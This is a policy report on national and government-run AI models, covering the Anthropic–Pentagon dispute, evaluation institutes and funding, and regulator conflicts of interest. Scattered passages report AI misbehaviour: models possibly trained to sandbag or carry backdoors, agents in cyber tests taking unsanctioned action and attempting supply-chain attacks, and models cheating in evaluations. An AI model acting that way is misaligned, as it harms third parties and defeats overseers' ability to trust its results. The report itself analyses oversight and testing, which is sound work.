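The two sides no longer describe the dispute in the same way. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC that Anthropic would not allow battlefield management or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those categories cover far more than the two uses in the court record. Anthropic did announce rules against using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software, but only in October, seven months after the designation.

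### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

The democratic objection to a supplier's refusal is serious, because voters can remove a president who abuses surveillance but not Amodei. A company can also change its rules whenever it likes, and a less scrupulous one could use that freedom to favour a political party or a foreign customer. Nor can an army sensibly depend on phoning its supplier during an operation, yet Michael stated in court papers that, in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

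This is a good reason for a government to buy from someone else, but a much weaker one for punishing the company that refused. Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. A company's refusal can block what a government wants to do only if no other supplier is good enough.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government with a model's weights controls how the model is used, whatever a vendor's policy says. Such control is a reasonable aim for an elected government, especially one that relies on foreign companies. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June, customers abroad lost access within hours, though neither they nor Anthropic had chosen this.

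But the government would also lose a supplier that could object in public. Anthropic never had the power to stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons, but its refusal forced officials to defend their position in the press and in two courts. An employee of a state institute could hardly have forced them to do that.

The designation may also discourage other companies from setting limits. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that no company could keep a promise of safety if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Some discouraging effect seems likely, though OpenAI still published its limits in July, four months after Anthropic's designation.

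#### Safeguards the state can't inspect

A government may also object that it can't inspect a supplier's closed model. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned of a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. This worry is legitimate because a supplier could train a model to do poor work on tasks it disapproves of, and the user might not notice.

Tests can reduce this risk. Before approving a new version of Claude, the Pentagon and its cloud providers examined it without Anthropic's supervision. Developers also often give CAISI, the government's testing body, versions without safety guardrails so it can see what the models can do. A state can therefore inspect a commercial model quite thoroughly by agreement with the developer. But no test can cover every situation, and the Pentagon's lawyers eventually focused on the danger that a future version could be secretly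 "poisoned".

Building a national model would solve only part of this problem. The state would know who had trained the model and on what data, and would have less reason to suspect a hostile supplier. But nobody could read the model's weights to find out what rules it follows. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model, which would presumably include one the government had built.

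### Strong courts and weak courts

The phrase "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law and the courts do. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March, only 17 days after the company sued. But in April the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation, after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a war.

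Both courts were deciding how the government could treat a supplier, so neither had to decide whether mass surveillance with Claude would be legal. A court may never rule on that question, because people seldom know that a secret programme is watching them and so can't easily sue. The law may also have gaps. A rule that lets police read public posts may have been harmless when an officer could read a few hundred a day, but a model could read everyone's. Even a country with strong courts therefore loses a safeguard when no outside supplier can object, although it has other ways to make up for the loss.

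In a country with weak courts, the ruler can decide which uses of AI are lawful. A supplier's refusal could then be one of the few obstacles to mass repression, or even to an AI-assisted seizure of power. But it would also be much easier to overcome, because a government that controls the judges can threaten a domestic company as Hegseth threatened Anthropic without risking an injunction. A foreign company can refuse more safely because its staff and assets are elsewhere.

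A national model most weakens safeguards against misuse by the government itself, because it replaces a foreign supplier that might refuse with an institute that the government controls. The UAE's state-owned Technology Innovation Institute, for example, could hardly resist pressure from Abu Dhabi as Anthropic resisted pressure from the Pentagon. But foreign suppliers aren't a reliable defence of human rights. Many will sell to anyone who pays, and a determined government can download a fairly good model.

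### Public substitutes

A state that runs its own model can replace much of the protection against misuse that a vendor would provide, and in some ways do better. Limits set by legislators, for example, avoid the complaint that unelected executives are telling an army what to do.

The host would log each request, who made it and the legal authority for it, in a form that the user can't edit. A separate body should keep a copy. The monitor on Claude Gov already scored prompts for risk, and the Pentagon could send such scores to its inspector general with little effort. Logs are a target for spies, so the copy would need to be as secure as the original.

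The law could require that some uses be approved in advance by someone outside the unit that wants them. Britain already does this for intrusive surveillance, where a minister and then a judicial commissioner must normally approve a warrant. A similar rule could apply before an agency runs a model over the records of a large part of the population. Legislators could also ban some uses. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Such legislation could take limits that now depend on each company's contract and apply them to every supplier and to the state's own model.

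Independent inspectors would need to read the logs, test the version of the model that its users have, and suspend access if they find abuse. They would also need to publish at least a summary of their findings, because nothing else would replace a provider's threat reports. If the ministry that runs the model appoints the inspectors and sets their budget, they are unlikely to use these powers against it. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose staff inspect the intelligence agencies, is a reasonable precedent.

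These measures would do more than a contract that the supplier cannot enforce. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, for example, banned mass surveillance, but Anthropic couldn't have checked whether the Pentagon was complying, whereas an inspector with the logs could. But all three measures depend on officials who can defy the government and keep their jobs, so they work best in countries that already have strong courts. Elsewhere, logging could make matters worse, because a ruler who controls the logs can see which officials are asking awkward questions.

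## Government capacity to evaluate national models

Inspectors need expertise as well as the legal right to test a national model. A serious dangerous-capability evaluation requires specialists, a lot of computing power, early access to the model, a version with reduced safeguards, a secure place to run it and someone with the authority to act on the result. Two of the best-equipped government institutes are in the UK and the US, but neither country has a national model programme like South Korea's. Japan backs a national model, and its institute had about 30 people in March 2026, compared with about 200 at the UK's, according to Japan AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

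### What a serious evaluation needs

Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a simulated network might have succeeded with better instructions or more attempts. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats the abilities a model has demonstrated as a lower bound on what it can do.

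Suppose that an AI agent has a 1% chance of completing an attack each time it tries. The chance that testers see nothing but failures in k independent attempts is

0.99^k

which is about 61% for 50 attempts and 0.7% for 500. Testers who stopped at 50 would more often than not see no sign of danger, while a criminal who ran the agent a thousand times would almost certainly succeed.

Giving an agent more attempts or more time to work uses more computing power. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes both its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. An institute that can't afford long runs will therefore tend to underrate the models it tests.

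The specialists have to cover several fields. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes four kinds of test: automated questions, tasks for agents, probing by experts, and trials that measure how much the model helps people. The automated tests cover many topics with little effort, but the institute would not draw strong claims from them alone. The others need biologists, chemists and hackers. Some also need security clearance, because predicting realistically how an attack would unfold often requires secret information about who might attempt it.

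#### Time and access

UK AISI estimates that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Full expert testing can take several weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers often get much less time. UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

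Charnock and colleagues also distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers, though the developer may supply a version without refusal training. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets testers fine-tune the model. With those probabilities, testers need fewer attempts to get a reliable estimate. White-box access gives testers all of the model's internals, including the signals used to adjust its weights during training. Deeper access makes hidden abilities easier to find, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest or careless tester to leak the developer's secrets.

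A government can probably get access to a national model more easily than to a commercial one. If it pays for the training, it can require early access, and South Korea's ministry has already had experts check training logs to see whether models were original. If the developer publishes the weights, any institute can fine-tune the model as a criminal would, but by then it is too late to prevent the release.

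#### Containment and authority

In 2024, UK AISI's security rules dealt largely with preventing leaks. Staff saw only what their role required, and used code names for each company and exercise. But in 2026, AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. It tightened its security, and said on 1 October that some work remained. Since this happened at one of the world's largest evaluation teams, a new team should probably have someone experienced check its containment before it runs its most dangerous tests.

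Neither the British nor the American institute can order a company to hand over a model. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework in August for testing models' hacking ability, but that companies can decline to take part. A ministry has more power over a developer it funds if it is willing to withhold chips or money until the developer fixes a fault.

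### Nine institutes compared

The staff numbers below are Japan AISI's figures for March 2026. The Canadian and Indian amounts come from government plans announced in 2024, and the Indian amount covers all the safety work in the country's national AI programme. A blank cell doesn't mean an institute has no staff or has done no testing.

| Institute | Staff or funding | Power over developers | Published testing work | Has it tested its own country's national model? |
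|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | About 200 staff | None; access is voluntary | Tests of many named models, especially on hacking | No programme like South Korea's |
| US | About 60 staff | None; access is by agreement | Tests of DeepSeek's models and, with the UK, Kimi K3 | No programme like South Korea's |
| EU (AI Office) | About 60 staff | Can demand access and fine developers | Joint tests with other institutes | |
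| Japan | About 30 staff | Gives technical support to government investigations | Joint tests, guides, an open-source testing tool | None in its 2025 report |
| South Korea | | The AI Basic Act provides for an institute and sets safety duties for developers | Joint tests | Helped assess contest models in January 2026 |
| Singapore | | Set up for research, not regulation | Joint tests, which it helped lead | |
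| India | 205 million rupees | Set up for research, not regulation | | |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Set up for research, not regulation | Joint tests | |
| France | Coordinates existing public bodies | Set up for research, not regulation | Joint tests | |

South Korea's institute is the only one in the table known to have helped test its own country's national models. It helped with the small safety part of the contest's January round. That part apparently did not cover weapons or hacking.

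Japan is further along in writing guides than in testing models. In September 2025, its institute released an open-source testing tool based on its own guides, and about ten companies have since been discussing improvements. But the institute lists the ability to evaluate models itself as a future goal. It has trouble hiring because AI specialists are scarce and civil-service rules limit what it can pay. It is also slow to react because it answers to a dozen ministries and agencies and shares work with five research bodies, each with its own rules for handling information. The cabinet's AI plan calls for immediately doubling the institute's staff.

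Governments may be able to build this capacity. In June 2023 the British technology department had one AI researcher, and by May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute had more than 30, according to UK AISI (2024). But Britain started early, when hardly any other government was competing for the same people.

### Money for building and money for testing

South Korea's science ministry is spending about 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion) on 13,000 advanced chips, according to the OECD's *인공지능안전연구소*, the entry for South Korea's safety institute in a database of national AI policies. That is roughly $85,000 a chip. The ministry wants the chips for research and business as well as for training national models.

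Canada and India have each announced one amount for computing and another for safety:

| Country | Computing | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024 budget | C$2 billion | C$50 million | 40 to 1 |
| India, plan of March 2024 | 45.6 billion rupees | 0.205 billion rupees | 223 to 1 |

These were plans, and later budgets may have changed them. To match Canada's ratio, South Korea would need to spend about 36.5 billion won on evaluation, a little less than the computing support it gives each team in its model contest. To match India's ratio, it would need to spend 6.5 billion won.

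The ratios depend heavily on which spending they include. Canada's C$2 billion is meant for many researchers and companies. Up to C$240 million of it is for Cohere, the country's best-known model developer, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1 if only that money is counted. India's plan has another 19.7 billion rupees for a centre that develops models, and including it would raise India's ratio to about 320 to 1. Chips also last several years, while an institute pays its staff every year. If South Korea's chips last five years, the figure comparable to an annual evaluation budget is their yearly cost of about 292 billion won.

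A deeper problem with using such a ratio as a target is that testing a model costs roughly the same whether it took $10 million or $1 billion to train, because the testers need the same biologists and simulated networks. If a competent institute costs $30 million a year, a country that spends $1.1 billion a year on building models would have a ratio of 37 to 1, and a country that spends $100 million would have a ratio of about 3 to 1, with equally good testing. A small builder therefore needs to spend a larger share on evaluation, but it is also the least likely to think it can afford to.

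A ratio can still show that a plan leaves almost nothing for testing. India's safety funding is about $2.5 million, which has to cover more than evaluation and would not pay a team the size of Japan's for long. An institute also needs the right to see a model or delay its release, which funding does not provide.

### What the strongest institutes have done

In May 2026 CAISI, the American institute, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. It also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier partnerships. It gets models with reduced safeguards, can bring in experts from across the government, and can test in classified settings. CAISI therefore has nearly everything a serious evaluation needs, but it cannot require one. The total of 40 is hard to interpret because a few days of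 automated questions and a month of expert probing would each count as one evaluation.

UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Since then it has published several tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models.

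In July, UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. South Korea's Motif 3 is probably close to DeepSeek V4 Pro in general capability. If its hacking ability is in proportion, it could be less than a year behind the leading models in one of the most dangerous skills. But it might be much worse at hacking than its general score suggests, and the only way to find out is to test it.

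#### Where they fall short

In 2024, UK AISI considered the science of evaluation too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, and said it had "a long way to go" before its tests came close to what a determined attacker could get out of a model. Its earlier *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* said the institute did not have the capacity to test every released model.

It also has trouble interpreting some of the tests it does run. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that gets the answer without doing the hacking will look more capable than it is, so someone has to review what the model did before trusting the score. UK AISI has released software to help with this review, but the work still requires skilled people.

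The institute has limited capacity, so it has to choose which models to test. In 2024 it focused on models likely to match or beat the best in the world, a standard no current national model would meet. It has since tested Chinese models that trail the best, but those are among the strongest that anyone can download. A model from Seoul or Abu Dhabi would be a lower priority, even though fewer people would have tested it.

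### Whether one country's tests can serve another

A small country would find it hard to match the British and American institutes, and might reasonably ask why it should build one at all. Governments can already share this kind of work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they set up in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Taiwan and the UAE back national models but don't belong to the network.

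The International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has mostly worked on methods. Its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which institutes led by the UK, Singapore and Japan tested how AI agents handled sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. An earlier exercise dealt with testing in different languages. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping proper logs.

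A small institute can follow the guide and download Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, which UK AISI says other governments already use. France's institute advises testers who are short of resources to work out first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then run quick tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. A country with a dozen good engineers could probably do that much for its national model.

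Shared test results are most useful when governments are assessing the same weights. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Any government can use that finding because the model it downloads is the one they tested. Results for a base model like Llama are less useful to a country that has fine-tuned it, because further training can change the model's behavior, as it changed the Swedish model's refusals.

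#### Secret tests

Tests for the most dangerous capabilities are the hardest to share. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about methods, but would withhold sensitive details such as questions about weapons or hacking. Publishing the questions could help attackers, and models could learn the answers in training. A government that hasn't seen the questions has to trust the result without being able to check it.

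Classified tests make it harder for outsiders to check a government's evaluations. The American order of June 2026 set up a secret benchmark for hacking ability, with a secret threshold. The government asks companies for up to 30 days' access to any model that crosses the threshold before they release it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Foreign governments, such as South Korea's, have even less chance of checking the benchmark than American scientists do.

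Sharing also requires the smaller country to trust the tester with its model, which is a commercial secret until it is released. CAISI (2026) said in February that it would continue to advocate for American interests in the network's discussions. A government that pays for a national model to depend less on the United States may not want to send it there for approval.

#### Local languages and restricted models

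Tests of dangerous capabilities transfer between countries better than tests of refusals. If a model can exploit a software flaw when someone asks in English, it has that ability wherever it runs. But a model that refuses a request in English may comply in Korean. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures. Foreign testers can therefore do much of the work on dangerous capabilities, but testing refusals in Korea, for example, requires people who know how a criminal there would phrase the request.

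A government is also unlikely to give foreign testers access to a model that it has trained on classified data or uses in its military. The developer could let them test an earlier version trained without that data, which would catch faults that both versions share. The country's own testers, who would need security clearance, would then have to evaluate any abilities the model gained from the classified data.

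Even a thorough test of a model by foreign evaluators does not cover the system around it. A ministry may connect its model to official email, a tax database or the controls of a power grid, and each connection creates new risks. Singapore's institute has written about how to test whole systems with the tools and data they will have in use. Only people with access to the ministry's systems can run such tests.

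Given these limits, a small country's job is fairly modest. It needs enough people to run shared tests in its own language, examine restricted models, test the systems its ministries use, and recognise when a result means it needs help from abroad. A team the size of Japan's might manage that for one or two national models if it had good engineers and early access. A larger institute, which already has the laboratories and experience, could test whether the models help people make biological weapons. But a foreign institute can't stop a launch in another country, so the government that pays for the model would have to decide in advance which results would make it delay the launch.

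## Governments as both developer and regulator

A government that regulates its own national model has a conflict of interest, because delaying the model to protect the public would set back a project the government wants to succeed. Commercial labs have the same conflict when they test their own models, but a government can overrule a lab. When the government is also the developer, there may be nobody outside the project with the power to stop it.

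### Four grades of conflict

The conflict of interest is mildest when one ministry both promotes and regulates an industry, but private companies build the products with their own money. Strict rules may slow the growth the ministry has promised, but the ministry loses little if any one product fails.

A regulator has a stronger conflict of interest when it judges a model that its own government paid for. Blocking it would waste public money and embarrass the minister who announced the model. Moving the regulator to another ministry helps only partly, because the ministers responsible for the regulator and the model still sit in the same cabinet.

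A state that owns the developer outright has even less reason to be strict. A fine would only move money from one public account to another, and the state would bear any losses from delay. The people who run the developer may also choose the regulator.

In the most serious cases, the law exempts the state's systems altogether. No regulator is then responsible for assessing them, and the only checks left are whatever the army or intelligence service has set up for itself.

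### The US Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear power is the best-documented case of a government both promoting and regulating a dangerous technology. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and in 1954 gave it the job of encouraging commercial nuclear power and keeping it safe. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry, according to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator. The AEC also developed and produced nuclear weapons, as the NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains.

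During the 1960s, critics complained that the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974, NRC historians report, even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies, perhaps because a regulator that nobody trusted was bad for the industry too. President Ford signed the law that split the AEC in October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that the NRC took over regulation the following January, and that a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over most of the AEC's other work.

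After the split, the officials who regulated reactors no longer worked for an agency that was trying to get reactors built. But when a presidential commission investigated the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, it found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

The split also left the government's own most dangerous work outside independent regulation. The NRC regulates civilian nuclear power, while the Department of Energy inherited the weapons plants and largely supervised their safety itself. Cleaning up the contamination at those plants has taken decades. A country that created an independent AI regulator but exempted its military models would repeat this arrangement.

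### Japan before Fukushima

To depend less on foreign energy, Japan promoted nuclear power more strongly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Governments give much the same reason for building national AI models. Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) shows how a regulator with a conflict of interest behaves in practice. The commission, which Japan's parliament appointed, interviewed 1,167 people. It found that the regulator, NISA, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could knock out all electricity at the plant. NISA also knew that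 the plant's private operator, TEPCO, had not prepared for this, but it gave no specific instructions to fix the problem.

TEPCO was supposed to finish checking its reactors against new earthquake standards by June 2009. It postponed the deadline to January 2016 on its own, and NISA let the delay continue. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had made none of the required reinforcements to the three reactors that melted down. NISA also told operators that they didn't need to consider a total loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for ignoring it.

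Besides the problem of NISA's place in the industry ministry, the commission found that NISA lacked expertise and so depended on the companies it regulated, which lobbied hard against new rules. It warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not be enough. TEPCO was a private company, so these problems arose under the mildest grade of conflict of interest.

The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that the ruling party wanted to take NISA, the nuclear regulator, out of the ministry. According to *Post-Fukushima Reforms within the Japanese Nuclear Power Sector*, by Han, Chin and colleagues, collusion and the regulator's lack of independence had for decades blocked the changes reformers wanted.

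It took the Fukushima disaster for Japan to replace NISA with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, in September 2012. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it, the first refusal of its kind. The refusal is fairly good evidence that separating regulation from promotion made a difference, though many of the authority's first staff came from NISA and the government went on promoting nuclear power.

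### How regulators treat public bodies

Even a separate regulator may go easier on public bodies than on companies. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) tested this in *When Governments Regulate Governments* using American environmental records for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and for 4,277 larger water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. About 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities were public.

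These industries allow a fair comparison because public and private facilities do nearly the same work under the same rules. Konisky and Teodoro also adjusted for differences such as size, past violations, local poverty and the state each facility was in.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: any violation | 9% more likely | Yes |
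| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utilities: failures to test or report | 29% more | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals: any penalty after a violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Power plants and hospitals: fine after a violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water utilities: formal enforcement after a violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

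The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that regulators punish them less. But the differences in violations are modest. The 20% increase in high-priority violations, for example, is about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

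The largest difference is in failures to test or report, which is also the difference most relevant to AI. Dirty source water can cause a health violation at a well-run utility, but a missed test is usually the management's fault. Most AI safety rules also require developers to test their products and report the results, so a state-backed developer might neglect similar duties.

Konisky and Teodoro give several reasons for the pattern. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. A fine on a public body takes money from the public the regulator is meant to protect, and the regulator can't realistically close the body down. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost several court rulings over its Tellico Dam and then got Congress to exempt the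 dam from the law.

Most of the public facilities that the Environmental Protection Agency and the states regulated belonged to cities and counties, not to the regulators. A ministry that judges an AI model it paid for has a more direct interest in the result, so the bias could be larger than in this study. But a national AI model also attracts far more attention than a town's water supply, which could reduce the bias.

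### South Korea

South Korea's science ministry both promotes and regulates AI. It funds the national model contest and administers the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law supports research, data centres and startups, and sets safety and transparency duties. The ministry and a national strategy committee jointly issued the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028, whose twelve areas include securing AI models, reforming regulation and strengthening defence with AI.

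The ministry acted in both roles in January, when it announced which teams had failed the first round. At the same press conference, its vice minister pointed out that Epoch AI, an American research organisation, had recognised all five teams' models as notable and that South Korea ranked third in the world by number of such models (Yoo, *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy*). A regulator with no stake in the contest would have had little reason to mention this.

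The ministry also drafted the decree that fills in the Act's details. The decree applies the safety duties for the most powerful models only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training the first K-EXAONE took about 1.5% of that, so the contestants' models probably escape those duties. The ministry did not necessarily choose the threshold to protect its contestants, since California uses the same one. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (about $22,000), and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

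#### The safety institute and ETRI

South Korea's AI Safety Institute is part of an AI developer, the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which lists it as a division on its website. According to its newsletter, ETRI joined the team led by NC AI in August 2025, as the only government-funded research institute chosen for the contest, and helped train a 100-billion-parameter model.

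The safety institute therefore helped to assess the contestants in January 2026 while its parent organisation was part of NC AI's team. There is no sign that this helped NC AI. The ministry eliminated it for weak performance and applicability, according to KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển*. Safety was also a small part of the score. The elimination ended this conflict of interest, but the institute still belongs to an organisation that builds its own language models and depends on government money.

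A similar overlap involved the National Information Society Agency, which supplied training data to NC AI's team and also ran one of the contest's tests. This was probably fair to the contestants if the agency gave all the teams comparable data, but it was still testing models it had helped to produce.

The safety institute has limited power. At its opening, its first director said it was not a regulator (*Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, The Asia Business Daily). It can advise and test, but the ministry decides what to do with the results.

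#### From funder to owner

South Korea's government may soon become part-owner of a frontier AI developer, through the equity it plans to buy in its frontier programme, which is due to start in March 2027. In late September the ministry said it had not decided whether to set up a special company for the purpose, according to The Korea Times.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has been the programme's chief advocate. In July he said frontier models were "almost like nuclear weapons" and that his ministry was trying to persuade the rest of the government to fund such a model. The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (2026) also reported his plan to fine-tune existing Korean models to find software vulnerabilities. Public bodies would use the result before the end of the year, and private companies perhaps later.

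A model that finds vulnerabilities can help attackers as well as defenders. In this case the ministry would commission the model, promote its use and administer the law that covers it. If a test showed the model was too dangerous to give to companies, Bae would have to disappoint the users he had promised it to.

### Saudi Arabia, India and the European Commission

Saudi Arabia has gone further in combining the roles. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) runs the national AI strategy, publishes AI ethics principles and enforces the personal data law. It also developed ALLaM, an Arabic language model that later passed to the state-owned company HUMAIN. SDAIA reports to the prime minister, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who also chairs HUMAIN. If SDAIA found that HUMAIN had misused personal data, it would be ruling against a company chaired by the official it reports to.

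India's IT ministry funds national models through the IndiaAI Mission, which also includes the country's AI safety institute. The same ministry administers India's main internet law and issues guidance on AI. On 1 March 2024 it told companies to get government permission before offering undertested models to the public. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March, and on 15 March the ministry dropped the permission requirement. The new funding may have had nothing to do with the change, since businesses had objected strongly and the rule was vague, but a regulator separate from the funder would have found it easier to show that the funding played no part.

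The European Commission has a milder conflict of interest. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and also has staff who promote AI innovation. The Commission contributed about €20 million to OpenEuroLLM, a project by European universities and companies to build open models. This is a small sum, and the Commission doesn't own the developers.

The Commission is also fairly independent of national governments' own projects. France backs Mistral, for instance, but French ministers do not run the Commission's AI Office. But the Commission wants Europe to have a strong AI company, and Mistral is the most obvious candidate. An official deciding whether to fine Mistral would know this, though they would have less to lose than a French minister who had backed the company.

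### National-security exemptions

None of these regulators has authority over every system that a state might build. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation uses them. A private contractor that runs a targeting system for an army is therefore exempt. Under the same article, the Act also does not affect member states' powers over national security.

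The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A system sold for both military and civilian use has to comply with the Act, and so does a military system that somebody later uses for a civilian purpose. Ordinary police work is not exempt either, so if an intelligence agency lent its model to detectives investigating burglaries, the Act would apply to that use.

These limits are hard to enforce because outsiders rarely know how an intelligence agency uses its systems. When a case does reach court, however, a government cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security, as the EU's highest court ruled in a 2020 case about British surveillance.

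South Korea's AI Basic Act similarly exempts AI developed and used only for defence or national security, as defined by presidential decree. Bae's vulnerability-finding model would probably not qualify for this exemption if companies could also use it. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, and does not cover national defence.

Governments have good reasons to exempt some of their own systems. An army can't publish the details of a cyber weapon, and a civilian regulator may lack the security clearance or the knowledge to judge one. Another body, such as a parliamentary intelligence committee, may still supervise an exempt system. The danger is greatest when a government exempts a system without assigning anyone else to check it. The exempt uses include cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which are among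 the most likely ways for a state's own AI to cause a catastrophe.

### The case for combining the roles

Few countries have enough AI specialists to staff both a developer and a separate regulator, and a ministry that funds model training can see the logs and talk to the engineers every day. But this access does not guarantee that the ministry has the expertise to regulate. Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, yet it lacked the knowledge to challenge the utility TEPCO.

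Direct control is a better argument. A minister in charge of a state-owned lab can tell it to stop without having to rely on fines, which Konisky and Teodoro's reasoning implies work badly on public bodies. South Korea's ministry could also withhold chips from a contestant the same day, while a regulator might spend months preparing a case that the company could then appeal.

Speed would matter a great deal if an AI agent escaped from a test, and a single ministry could shut down the computers without first negotiating with another agency. This is a reason to give somebody emergency powers, but an independent regulator could have them too. It does not justify letting the ministry alone decide whether the model is safe to release or switch back on.

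A minister's direct control over a lab helps only if the minister wants to use it to make the lab more careful. It therefore helps most when the lab is careless and the minister is cautious, and it does not help if the minister is pushing the lab to move fast.

### Possible remedies

A separate agency is the obvious remedy, but its independence depends on how it is set up. The Fukushima commission wanted parliament to have the final say on the new regulator's commissioners, and wanted the regulator to publish minutes of its meetings with organizations that promote nuclear power. It also proposed a strict "no-return rule" barring staff from going back to the ministries they came from. An official who expects to return to a ministry soon has a reason not to annoy it. For South Korea, a useful first step would be to move the safety institute out of ETRI and give it a budget that the science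 ministry doesn't control.

Privatising the developer would remove the problem of state ownership, but it would bring back commercial pressures. Konisky warned that privatisation can reduce accountability, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). He suggested that governments could instead give public bodies stronger incentives to comply and more help with compliance. A state lab could, for example, receive money that it may spend only on safety testing.

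Outside auditors could test state models without answering to the ministry if they don't depend on it for work. That independence may be difficult to find in a small market. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) describes a visit to Selectstar, a private South Korean company that looks for faults in AI services. Despite its relevant experience, Selectstar would have a conflict of interest in auditing the contest because it joined SK Telecom's team.

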